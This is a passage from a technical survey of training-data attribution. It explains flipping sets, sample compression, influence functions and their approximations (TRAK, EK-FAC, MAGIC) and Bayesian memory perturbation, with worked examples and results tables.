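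The experiments used logistic regression on five text classification tasks. The results below are for inputs that the language model BERT turned into lists of numbers. Percentages are of all test examples.

| Task | Search found a set | Retraining flipped the prediction | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 79% | 72% | 303 |
| Essay grades | 9% | 8% | 135 |
| Emotions | 83% | 71% | 327 |
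| Hate speech | 53% | 44% | 239 |
| Tweets | 90% | 68% | 569 |

Yang and colleagues write that removing the sets they found almost always flipped the prediction, but for tweets about a quarter of the sets failed to flip it. A set that flips the prediction usually exists, because we could remove every example of the predicted class. The search fails when the estimated effects of removing examples don't add up to enough to flip the prediction, so the low figure for essays doesn't mean that their grades are robust.

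A flipping set can be as small as one example. In one case, the model wrongly labelled as negative a review that praised a film for rising above a plot about sex, drugs and show tunes. Deleting a single negative training review that also mentioned sex and drugs would have reversed the prediction. Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use such sets to contest automated decisions, by arguing that the examples are mislabelled or irrelevant. Many predictions made with high confidence also had small flipping sets, so set size gives information beyond the predicted probability. But a prediction can have several flipping sets, so finding one doesn't show that its members are uniquely responsible.

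For neural networks, Ilyas and colleagues used datamodel weights to search for the smallest set of training examples whose removal flips a prediction, which they call the query's data support. They count a prediction as flipped when the average correct-class margin of retrained networks falls below zero. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, they removed the 10 training images with the highest weights, then the top 20, the top 40 and so on, retraining each time. From the results, they estimated how many images they would have to remove for the margin to reach zero, and added 20% to that number to be safe.

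About half of the test images had an estimated support of 250 training images or fewer, which is 0.5% of the training set, and a fifth had fewer than 40. Retraining without the estimated support flipped the prediction for over 90% of the 300 test images. Ilyas and colleagues also chose images to remove by influence functions, TracIn or feature similarity, but even with the best of these methods, they had to remove more than 600 training images per test image to flip a fifth of the predictions.

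One probable reason for the difference is that datamodels handle small groups of duplicates better, because random subsets often leave out all but one copy.

When a query has a small data support, its correct classification depends on those few training images. Mislabelling training images affects predictions more than removing them does. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 well-chosen training images was enough to flip the prediction.

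### Sample compression

Sufficient sets have a longer history in learning theory. In an unpublished 1986 manuscript, Littlestone and Warmuth proposed what became known as sample compression, in which one rule picks a few training examples and another uses them to build a classifier that labels the whole training set correctly.

The rule for rebuilding a classifier from the kept examples can differ from ordinary training. For the four points on a line, we could keep only the smallest positive example, 1, and rebuild a classifier that labels every point from 1 upward positive. This classifier labels all four points correctly, but a support vector machine trained on {1} alone would label every point positive.

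A small set implies a bound on the error because the examples left out serve as test data. Suppose the scheme picks k of N examples. Fix k positions in the training set in advance and rebuild a classifier from the examples there. It has never used the other N − k examples, so if its true error is above ε, it labels them all correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^(N−k). There are (N choose k) ways to choose the positions. The probability that any choice gives a classifier with error above ε and no mistakes on the rest is therefore at most

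(N choose k)(1 − ε)^(N−k).

Setting this equal to δ gives a value of ε that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

We can do better with a stable scheme, which picks the same examples when some of the unpicked ones are missing, as a support vector machine does. Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, call this the preference property and use it to bound the probability that one new example would change the picks. Since a misclassified example always changes the support vectors, this also bounds a support vector machine's error. Their ε solves

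(N choose k)(1 − ε)^(N−k) = (δ/N) Σₘ (m choose k)(1 − ε)^(m−k),

where m runs from k to N − 1. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bounds are as follows.

| Examples picked | Counting argument | Bousquet and colleagues' bound | Campi and Garatti's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 30% | 35% | 13% |

Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, proved that no better bound of this kind follows from the preference property alone.

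The smallest possible size of a set depends on how flexible the classifiers are. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is 3. Floyd and Warmuth (1995), in *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, asked whether every class has a compression scheme of a size proportional to d. For decades, the best general bound was exponential in d or worse. In November 2026, Cai, Gupta and colleagues proved in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* that a size of order d² log² d is enough for every class. *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2026) also requires the rebuilt classifier to belong to the original class, and proves a bound exponential in d.

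These theorems guarantee that some picking rule and some rebuilding rule exist, but the rebuilding rule can be very different from the algorithm that trained a given network. The picked examples therefore may not be the ones that the network's predictions depend on.

### Pick-to-Learn

The network support vectors of Snyder and Vishwanath don't let us rebuild a network by ordinary training, and neither do Deep Support Vectors. Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, solve this by changing how we train. Their procedure works with any learning algorithm:

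1. Start with an initial model and an empty set T.
2. Among the examples outside T, find the one with the highest loss.
3. If the model classifies even that example correctly, stop.
4. Otherwise, add it to T, train on T, and return to step 2.

On the four-point data, suppose the initial model classifies every point as positive, the inner algorithm is the hard-margin support vector machine, and ties go to the smaller number. The procedure first picks −4, after which the machine classifies every point as negative. It then picks 1, which puts the boundary at −1.5 and leaves −1 on the wrong side. After it picks −1, the machine is f(x) = x, which classifies 3 correctly, and the procedure stops. The result, {−4, −1, 1}, is sufficient but not the smallest sufficient set, because −4 has a multiplier of zero.

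An example that the procedure never picks never had the highest loss, so deleting it and running the procedure again leaves every pick the same. Running the procedure on T alone also gives the same picks. The third and fourth properties of support vectors therefore hold for any inner algorithm, including a neural network, as long as training on the same list of examples always gives the same model. No other method so far guarantees both properties for a whole network.

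The guarantees apply to the full procedure, however. Paccagnan and colleagues start each round from the previous round's network, so training once on all of T could produce a different network. Pick-to-Learn also builds a new network whose sufficient set we know, so it can't explain one already trained in the usual way.

In the main experiment, a network with three hidden layers learned to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 using 1,000 images. Half of the images were used to train the initial model, and the procedure was run on the rest. The bound on the error averaged 14.3%, and the test error was 7.2%. The standard alternative, which sets some images aside for testing, gave a slightly better bound of 12.9% but a higher test error of 7.9%. A bound of 14.3% corresponds to just under 50 picked images out of 500. But the initial model also depends on the other 500, so a set sufficient for the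 final network has to include them.

Repeated training is slow. Pick-to-Learn took about two minutes per run in this small experiment, compared with five seconds for the alternative. The version in *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025), for networks that learn a sequence of tasks, adds several examples per round, which can reduce the number of rounds. Wrong labels are also a problem, because the procedure can't stop until the model's predictions match the labels of all remaining examples. It therefore has to pick any mislabelled example whose given label the model wouldn't otherwise predict, just as such examples become support vectors in a soft-margin machine.

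### Data pruning as a test of sufficiency

Data pruning discards part of the training set to reduce the computation needed for training, using rules that are also meant to identify the examples that matter. One rule discards the examples with the fewest forgetting events, which are the moments in training when a network goes from classifying an example correctly to misclassifying it. Another measures each example's error norm early in training and discards the examples with the smallest norms first. The error norm is the length of the vector of predicted probabilities minus the target vector. If a network gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three classes and the first is correct, the difference is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the error norm is 0.37.

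Both rules keep the examples that are difficult for the network, much as a support vector machine keeps the ones near its boundary. They also tend to keep mislabelled examples, which are difficult because their labels are wrong. Paccagnan and colleagues point out that such rules don't provide a compression scheme or enforce the preference property, though we could use them to choose the next example in Pick-to-Learn.

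Pruning studies usually check whether test accuracy stays the same. This is a weaker test than checking whether the kept examples are sufficient for the whole model, because two classifiers that are each right on 95% of inputs can disagree on up to 10% of them. To test whether the kept examples are sufficient for a particular prediction, we would have to train several networks on them and several on the full set, then compare the two groups' outputs on that query.

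## Influence functions and derivatives through training

Measuring the effect of removing an example takes at least one new training run, and usually many. Influence functions consider a tiny change in the example's weight instead of its removal. If the model is at a well-behaved minimum of its loss, we can calculate the derivative with respect to that weight from the trained model alone. A neural network isn't at such a minimum, so the same calculation gives a different quantity. Researchers first computed the intended derivative for large networks in 2025.

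### The derivative at a minimum

Give each training example i a weight sᵢ, and let θ(s) be the parameters that minimize the weighted loss Σᵢ sᵢℓᵢ(θ). As before, a weight of 1 keeps an example and a weight of 0 deletes it. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

Σⱼ sⱼ∇ℓⱼ(θ(s)) = 0.

This remains true as sᵢ changes, so the derivative of the left side with respect to sᵢ is zero too. The weight sᵢ enters the sum directly, as the factor in front of ∇ℓᵢ, and indirectly, because θ(s) moves. At full weight this gives

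∇ℓᵢ + H·(dθ/dsᵢ) = 0, so dθ/dsᵢ = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

H is the Hessian of the total loss, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. By the chain rule, the influence of example i on a prediction f(x) is

−∇f(x)·H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

Deleting the example lowers its weight by 1, so the estimate of the retrained prediction is f(x) + ∇f(x)·H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. The derivation requires a loss with second derivatives. The hinge loss has no second derivative at its kink, where support vectors on the margin have zero influence.

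If there is no separate penalty on the parameters, the influences of all training examples on any prediction add up to zero, so they are not shares of the prediction. This is because multiplying all the examples' weights by the same positive number doesn't move the minimum of the training loss.

The method comes from statistics, where Jaeckel and Hampel introduced it in the 1970s. Koh and Liang brought it to machine learning in 2017.

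### Fitting a constant to 0, 0 and 3

Suppose we fit a constant c to the numbers 0, 0 and 3, with half the squared error as the loss. The fit is the mean, 1. Each number adds 1 to the second derivative of the total loss, H, so H = 3. The gradient for the number 3 is c − 3 = −2, so its influence on c is −(−2)/3 = 2/3, and the estimate for deleting it is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Refitting to the two remaining numbers gives 0.

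If the number 3 has weight s, the fit is c = 3s/(2 + s). The slope of this curve is 2/3 at s = 1 and 3/2 at s = 0. The denominator, 2 + s, is the Hessian, which falls from 3 to 2 as the example is removed. The influence estimate leaves out this change and divides the example's gradient, −2, by 3. Dividing by 2 instead gives the correct change in c, a decrease of 1.

Using the Hessian of the remaining examples in this way is a Newton step, which Pregibon applied to logistic regression in 1981. It is exact when the loss is quadratic in the parameters. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) propose a correction that takes less computation, in which they calculate the Newton step for each example separately and add up the results. In linear and logistic regression, this multiplies each influence estimate by 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage. Here h is 1/3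 for each number.

| Deleted | True fit | Influence estimate | Rescaled estimate | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both 0s | 3 | 1.67 | 2 | 3 |

The rescaled estimate is too small for the pair because each correction accounts for removing only one example's curvature. The Newton step accounts for removing both, but it needs a new inverse matrix for every set we delete.

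Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the estimates on logistic regression, using features that pretrained networks or word counts had extracted from images, text and sound. When they deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the training set, influence functions typically underestimated the resulting change, while the rescaled version came close to it. The two agreed when there were many examples per parameter or a strong penalty, because a single example then contributes little of the curvature. In another test, they added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training set. Influence functions underestimated its effect on the prediction for that image, which is a problem for anyone using them to look for bad data.

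The error grows with the number of parameters. For logistic regression with d random features and n examples, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proves that the typical error from deleting one example is about d/n² for the Newton step and d^(3/2)/n² for the influence estimate, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 features, the influence estimate's error is therefore about ten times the Newton step's. For groups, *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) shows that the influence estimate is smaller than the Newton step when the deleted examples are all copies of one another, as with the two zeros.

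### What goes wrong in a neural network

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. Both assumptions fail in the network f(x) = abx, trained on the single example x = 1 with label 1, using half the squared error as the loss.

Every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum. At a = b = 1, raising a slightly and lowering b by the same amount hardly changes the output, so the loss has zero curvature in that direction and H has no inverse. Even before we delete an example, there is no unique solution to follow.

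Suppose instead that training stops early, at a = b = 0.5. The output is then 0.25, and the Hessian H has diagonal entries of 0.25 and off-diagonal entries of −0.5. The curvature in the direction in which a and b increase equally is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. H now has an inverse, but the formula gives the example an influence of −1.5 on its own output. This would mean that more weight on an example with label 1 lowers the output, although every training step on that example raises it.

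The usual remedy has two parts. For one output, the Hessian of an example's loss is the sum of

ℓ″·∇f∇fᵀ and ℓ′·∇²f,

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the left term and drops the right one. It has no negative curvature as long as the loss is a convex function of the output, which holds for the squared and cross-entropy losses. In the example, the left term is 0.25 in all four entries, and the dropped term is −0.75 in the two off-diagonal entries. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) points out that for networks with the nonlinearity max(0, z), the dropped term is always zero within a layer but can be nonzero between layers. Dropping it can therefore lose useful information as well as remove instability.

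The other part is damping, which adds a small number λ to each diagonal entry so that flat directions no longer prevent inversion. With the Gauss-Newton matrix, the example's influence on its own output is 0.625 when λ = 0.1 and 0.375 when λ = 0.5. The sign is now right, but the size depends on our choice of λ.

### The problem that the estimates solve

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identified an optimization problem to which these modified estimates do correspond. Let θₛ be the trained parameters, finished or not. To measure the effect of removing example z from N examples, we minimize

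(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ) − (1/N)·ℓ_z(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

The term Dᵢ measures how far the network's output on training example i has moved from its output at θₛ. It is a Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new output minus the linear approximation to the loss around the old output. With the squared or cross-entropy loss, minimizing it is equivalent to training on the network's own old predictions instead of the labels. Solving the whole problem gives parameters that do worse on z, while the other terms keep the network's training predictions and parameters close to what they were.

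If we leave out the middle term, θₛ is an exact minimum, even if training stopped early. The derivative of each Dᵢ with respect to the output is also zero there, so the ℓ′ term of the Hessian vanishes, leaving exactly the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) emphasizes, the estimate with this matrix is an exact influence for the proximal problem rather than an approximation to the ordinary one. We still make an error when we extend the derivative linearly to a whole deletion. In the three-number example with λ = 0, the proximal solution is 0, but the estimate is still 1/3.

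Bae and colleagues divide the difference between an influence estimate and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from the initial parameters, while the estimate starts from the trained ones.
- Damping keeps the parameters near their trained values.
- If training stopped early, further training would change the network even without a deletion, and the proximal problem excludes this change.
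- The estimate follows a straight line.
- The software solves the equations with H only approximately.

Networks were trained on several tasks, and 20 random training examples were deleted one at a time. Each part of the difference was measured by how much it changed the network's outputs. The first three parts accounted for most of the difference. For a small language model, early stopping contributed the most. In logistic regression, all five parts were small.

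The next table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and the actual changes in test loss for networks trained on 6,000 handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Continuing from the trained parameters | Proximal problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
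| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation between about −0.45 and 0.45 could easily be due to chance, so the estimates show no clear relation to the results of retraining from the start for any of the five networks. This is a hard test for any method, since deleting one image in 6,000 has a tiny effect, but the same estimates passed it for the proximal problem.

These results changed how researchers understood earlier failures. In 2020, Basu, Pope and Feizi had found that influence functions often predicted the effect of retraining badly in deep networks, and they called the estimates fragile. Accuracy depended on the network's width and depth, the weight decay, the method of inverting H and the choice of query. Bae and colleagues reply that the estimates are accurate for a different quantity, which is still useful for finding mislabelled examples.

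That reply is fair, but the proximal problem is a poor guide to what the network would have predicted without an example. In the three-parameter network that needed Q to learn a feature, Q ends training on the flat part of its hinge loss, so its gradient and influence estimate are zero. Both stay zero after a small step away from the trained parameters. But retraining without Q lowers the score at (0, 1) from 0.59 to 0.

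*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the proximal problem to groups of examples and tests group estimates against its solution. Agreement with that solution confirms that a calculation is accurate, but provides little evidence about the results of retraining.

### LiSSA, EK-FAC and TRAK

A network with 10 million parameters has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, so nobody inverts it directly. LiSSA never forms the matrix. To approximate H⁻¹v for a vector v, it starts with u = v and repeatedly replaces u by

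v + (I − H)u,

estimating Hu from a random batch each time. If H is scaled suitably, u converges to H⁻¹v, but slowly in nearly flat directions. For a direction with curvature 0.01, H⁻¹ multiplies by 100, while the first 100 terms of the series multiply by only 63. Stopping there has the same effect in that direction as adding damping of about 0.006.

K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix one layer at a time and ignores the interactions between layers. It approximates each layer's block of the matrix as a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this leaves two million entries to store instead of a trillion. EK-FAC keeps the directions K-FAC finds but corrects the curvature along each, which takes another pass over the data. *Studying Large Language Model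 Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) used EK-FAC with damping to apply influence functions to large language models.

Cruder approximations are also common. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes GradSim and TrackStar. GradSim replaces H with the identity matrix, so it compares gradients directly, while TrackStar replaces H with the average products of compressed gradients. The researchers found no clear improvement from EK-FAC's correction in their experiments and used plain K-FAC.

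TRAK, the method for which Park and colleagues devised the linear datamodeling score, approximates the network before it approximates the Hessian:

1. Replace the network by its straight-line approximation around the trained parameters. Its features are the gradients ∇f(xᵢ; θ).
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to compress it to a list of k numbers, φᵢ.
3. Apply a leave-one-out formula for linear models to the compressed features.
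4. Average over several trained networks and shrink small scores toward zero.

The score in step 3 is usually simplified to the derivative of example i's loss with respect to its output, times φ(x)·(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ, where Φ is the table of all compressed training gradients. For a network with 300 million parameters and k = 1,024, storing the random matrix alone would take more than a terabyte, so Park and colleagues generate its entries as needed.

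*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the error from each of TRAK's first three steps. The leave-one-out formula adds little error. The straight-line approximation can cause an error as large as the effect being estimated, and compression shrinks large estimated effects more than small ones. By the paper's bounds, compressing the gradients a hundredfold shrinks an example's estimated effect on itself about a hundredfold, and its estimated effect on an unrelated query about tenfold. TRAK can therefore get the exact ranking wrong but still separate examples with large effects from those with small ones. The main theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, whereas most modern networks have more.

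### MAGIC: differentiating the training run

None of these methods computes how the trained network depends on an example's weight if training doesn't end at a minimum. But that dependence has a derivative of its own. Fix the initial parameters and the order of the batches, and let each gradient step use the weights:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η Σᵢ sᵢ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ), summed over the batch at step t.

The final parameters are then a function of the weights, however flat the loss is and whenever training stops. MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the derivative of a query's loss or output with respect to every weight by working backward through this calculation:

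1. Start with g, the gradient of the query's output at the final parameters.
2. Go back one step. For each example in that step's batch, add −η∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)·g to its influence.
3. Replace g by (I − ηHₜ)g, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch loss at θₜ.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the start of training.

After each replacement, g is the gradient of the final output with respect to the parameters at that earlier point. TracIn's sum omits this replacement. For optimizers such as Adam, the same procedure also goes backward through the optimizer's running averages.

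We can check the recursion on the model f(x) = wx that we trained earlier on the examples 1 and 2, both with label 1, with a step size of 0.1. Here I − ηH is 0.5. The first training step contributes 0.1 to the first example's influence on w, and the second step halves this to 0.05 and adds 0.07, for a total of 0.12.

| Steps | Example | Contribution over the run | Influence through training | Fall in w without it |
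|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2 | −3.52 | −0.08 | −0.40 |

After 100 steps, the model has reached its minimum, and the influence through training equals −∇f·H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ with H = 5, so the two definitions agree where the older one applies. The derivative is exact in every row, but it underestimates the effect of removing an example, because a derivative describes small changes and removal deletes half of the training set. The underestimate is large for the example at 2, which supplies four fifths of the curvature.

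Going backward through training requires the parameters at every step, in reverse order. Storing all the intermediate results would take terabytes even for a small digit classifier. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that saves only a few states and recomputes the others by repeating parts of the training run. For a run of 1,000 steps divided into tenths, and each tenth into tenths again, the method stores about 30 states at a time and takes about as much computation as four training runs.

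### The need for smooth training

A derivative predicts the effect of deleting a training example only if it stays roughly constant as that example's weight changes. Ordinary training often does not meet this condition. Engstrom and colleagues found that derivatives through standard training routines were often infinite and generally useless for improving the training setup.

To measure smoothness, researchers train a model three times: with the original setup, with a small change to it, and with twice that change. If training is smooth, the trained parameters move in much the same way from the first run to the second as from the second to the third. The researchers then choose a version of the training routine that does well on this test. For an image classifier, it helped to widen the network, normalize the signals before each nonlinearity instead of after it, and scale down the final outputs.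 The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones.

Ilyas and Engstrom mention a simpler option, which is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. MAGIC then attributes nothing to the data used in those steps, which could leave out a good deal because networks learn many of their basic features early in training. Either way, if the original training routine was not smooth, MAGIC's attributions describe a network trained by a modified routine.

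### How well MAGIC predicts deletions

Ilyas and Engstrom measured MAGIC's linear datamodeling score for the loss on each query. After each random deletion of training examples, they retrained with the same seed and batches.

When Ilyas and Engstrom deleted 1% of the CIFAR-10 images used to train ResNet-9, a small image classifier, MAGIC's average rank correlation was 0.96. The best of the existing methods they tested, TRAK and EK-FAC, reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the other methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes. TRAK's and EK-FAC's predictions were off by orders of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them on the same graph.

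These large improvements show that earlier methods did poorly mostly because they approximated the derivative badly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK, which averages over several networks and so estimates the average effect of a deletion rather than its effect on one network. MAGIC's correlations fell as the share of training examples deleted rose toward 20%, because the linear approximation becomes less accurate farther from the full training set.

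Random deletions also rarely remove a whole group of near-duplicates. MAGIC adds up the influences of individual examples, so it cannot represent the extra effect of deleting such a group together.

### Many queries at once

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, which takes three to five times as long as training. For one CIFAR-10 query, this is about 15 minutes on one GPU, and TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times longer. But TRAK and EK-FAC can reuse most of their work for further queries, whereas MAGIC would take over 100 days on one GPU to attribute all 10,000 test images.

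The amount of computation matters less if we only care about one overall number. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC for imitation learning, in which a model learns to act from recorded demonstrations. It computes how the weight of each demonstration affects a single measure of performance in the target setting, so one backward pass is enough to score every demonstration.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed for many separate queries. Because differentiation is linear, a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their influences. After a number of such passes, they approximate each query's list of influences by the closest combination of the lists those passes returned. To find that combination, they pair each backward pass with a forward pass that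 computes how the final parameters respond when the weights on all the training examples change in given proportions.

The choice of weighted sums depends on the goal. A few queries have much larger influences than the rest, so a method can recover most of the total from those few and still do badly on a typical query. One of the two methods in the paper, SPELL, is therefore designed to give all queries equal importance. The table shows its linear datamodeling scores for 500 queries, with 1% of the training data deleted. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 92 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

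| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10 | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sums | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL uses a fifth as many passes as MAGIC and reaches about half its correlation. Much better results may not be possible. If the 500 queries had unrelated influences of equal size, 50 random sums would give a correlation of about √(50/500) = 0.32, which matches the measured score on TinyStories. Different predictions thus seem to depend on the training data in largely different ways, which leaves little shared structure that could be used to reduce the number of passes.

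### Errors in methods that follow the training run

Several methods approximate the backward calculation through the training run. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied where the errors in these approximations come from. They left one example out of one training step, continued training with the same batches, and compared the resulting change in a validation loss with the estimated change.

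The largest avoidable error came from assuming the wrong optimizer. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most people train with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. AdamW divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its gradients, so removing an example from one batch also changes the scaling of later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that tracks these averages. The table gives the rank correlations between the predicted and actual changes.

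| Model | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Even with the right optimizer, the estimates are poor at higher learning rates, because each step is larger and the straight-line approximation to it is less accurate. The errors also accumulate, so estimates are much better for examples used near the end of training than for those used at the beginning. Deng and colleagues found the same trade-off when they used the scores to choose training examples. Looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, while looking 25 steps ahead worked best at 0.0001.

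These correlations are not directly comparable with MAGIC's. MAGIC avoids the mismatch by differentiating the actual optimizer, and its tests used training routines chosen for smoothness and deleted hundreds of examples at a time. But MAGIC relies on the same linear approximation, so a high learning rate could cause it similar problems.

More computation can't remove that error as long as we use only first derivatives. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, adds higher ones. In the three-number example, lowering the weight of the 3 by u gives

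c = 1 − (2/3)u − (2/9)u² − (2/27)u³ − …

At u = 1, the estimates are 1/3, 1/9 and 1/27 with one, two and three derivatives, and they approach the true value of 0. The series converges more slowly if the deleted examples supply most of the curvature. For the identical examples B and C in the earlier regression, the true w becomes negative, but the estimate doesn't until we include the eighth derivative.

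A table of all second derivatives would need one entry for every pair of training examples. Gunn instead chooses random directions in the space of weights and runs the training calculation on short polynomials in place of ordinary numbers. The coefficients of the result contain the higher derivatives in each direction. This calculation doesn't depend on the query, so its results can be reused for every query.

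For a small number of deletions, Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as we like, using an amount of computation that grows roughly with the inverse square of the error. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.1 would take on the order of 100 times as much computation as training. The proof assumes that the terms of the series shrink quickly, a condition Gunn calls stability and has checked only on microgpt, a very small language model.

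## Prediction error times uncertainty as a measure of relevance

A training example's effect on the model's output for that same example is roughly the model's error on the example times the model's uncertainty about it. This explains why influence estimates for some examples' effects on their own outputs are large.

In linear regression with a noise variance of 1, removing an example changes its fitted value by exactly e·v, where e is the fitted value minus the label and v is the variance of the prediction when we fit without the example. For instance, fitting a constant to 0, 0 and 3 gives 1, so the error for the 3 is −2. The mean of the other two numbers has a variance of ½, so the product is −1, and removing the 3 lowers the fit from 1 to 0. For one of the zeros, the error is 1 and the product is ½, which matches the refitted value of 1.5.

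In *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023) extend this rule to neural networks and many training algorithms, using a derivation that starts from Bayesian statistics. They compare the examples with the largest effects to support vectors.

### Removing an example from a Bayesian model

A Bayesian model has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single best value. We start from a prior distribution and multiply it by one likelihood per training example. An example's likelihood measures how well each possible parameter value predicts it. After rescaling, the product is the posterior distribution. To remove an example, we divide the posterior by that example's likelihood.

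The division is easy in a conjugate model, where the prior and the likelihoods have the same mathematical form. Each distribution is specified by a few numbers called natural parameters. Multiplying distributions adds these parameters, and dividing subtracts them. Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times and tails 3 times, and we started by treating all probabilities of heads as equally likely. The natural parameters are the counts, 7 and 3. Removing one head changes them to 6 and 3, which lowers the average estimate of the probability of heads from 0.67 to 0.64. Removing one tail instead raises it to 0.73. The tail has twice the effect because the model's error on it is twice as large.

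Contributions to a bell curve's natural parameters add up exactly, even when effects on the mean don't. These parameters are, up to a constant factor, the precision (one divided by the variance) and the precision times the mean. In the fit to 0, 0 and 3 with a flat prior, each number adds 1 to the precision and its own value to the product. The totals are 3 and 3, so the mean is 1. Removing both zeros leaves 1 and 3, so the mean becomes 3, which matches the refit. The influence estimate of that mean was 1.67.

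### The Memory-Perturbation Equation

The likelihoods of a neural network aren't conjugate. The Bayesian learning rule of Khan and Rue therefore approximates the posterior by a simple distribution, such as a bell curve over the parameters, and improves it step by step:

λ_new = (1 − ρ)λ − ρ Σⱼ gⱼ(λ).

Here λ is the vector of natural parameters and ρ is the step size. The term gⱼ is the natural gradient of example j's average loss, which is the gradient rescaled to account for how much each change in λ changes the distribution. The sum also includes a term for the prior.

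Each step has the same form as a conjugate model in which example j contributes −ρgⱼ. We can therefore estimate the result of removing a set M of examples by subtracting their contributions:

λ without M ≈ λ + ρ Σⱼ gⱼ(λ), summed over the examples in M.

This is the Memory-Perturbation Equation. With suitable approximations, the learning rule becomes many familiar training algorithms, and the equation gives a sensitivity measure for each. In the table, L is the total loss, H is its Hessian, and s is Adam's running average of each parameter's squared gradient.

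| Algorithm | Training step | Estimated change in θ without example i, up to step size |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | −ρ∇L | ∇ℓᵢ |
| Adam | −ρ∇L/√s | ∇ℓᵢ/√s |
| Newton's method | −H⁻¹∇L | H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ |

Each measure estimates the effect of removing an example by taking a training step on that example backward. At a minimum of the training loss, the row for Newton's method is the ordinary influence estimate, but we can compute all three measures at any point in training. They also suggest that TracIn, which compares plain gradients, should include the optimizer's scaling when a network is trained with something other than plain gradient descent.

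The equation is exact for conjugate models because the contributions of the remaining examples don't depend on λ. In a neural network, these contributions do depend on λ, and the estimate ignores how they would change. *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* (Khan, 2025) derives the missing correction, which has one term for each remaining example. We could reduce the error by using a more flexible distribution, which makes the correction smaller, or by approximating the correction. Neither helps much if removing an example would have led training to a different solution from the start.

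### Error times variance

With half the squared error or the cross-entropy loss, an example's gradient is

∇ℓᵢ = eᵢ∇f(xᵢ),

where eᵢ is the prediction minus the label. For two classes, the prediction is the probability p of one class and the label is 1 or 0. (The error signal in the sums over the training run was the same quantity with the opposite sign.) By the Newton row of the table, removing the example moves the parameters by about eᵢH⁻¹∇f(xᵢ). Taking the inner product with ∇f(xᵢ) gives the change in the example's own output:

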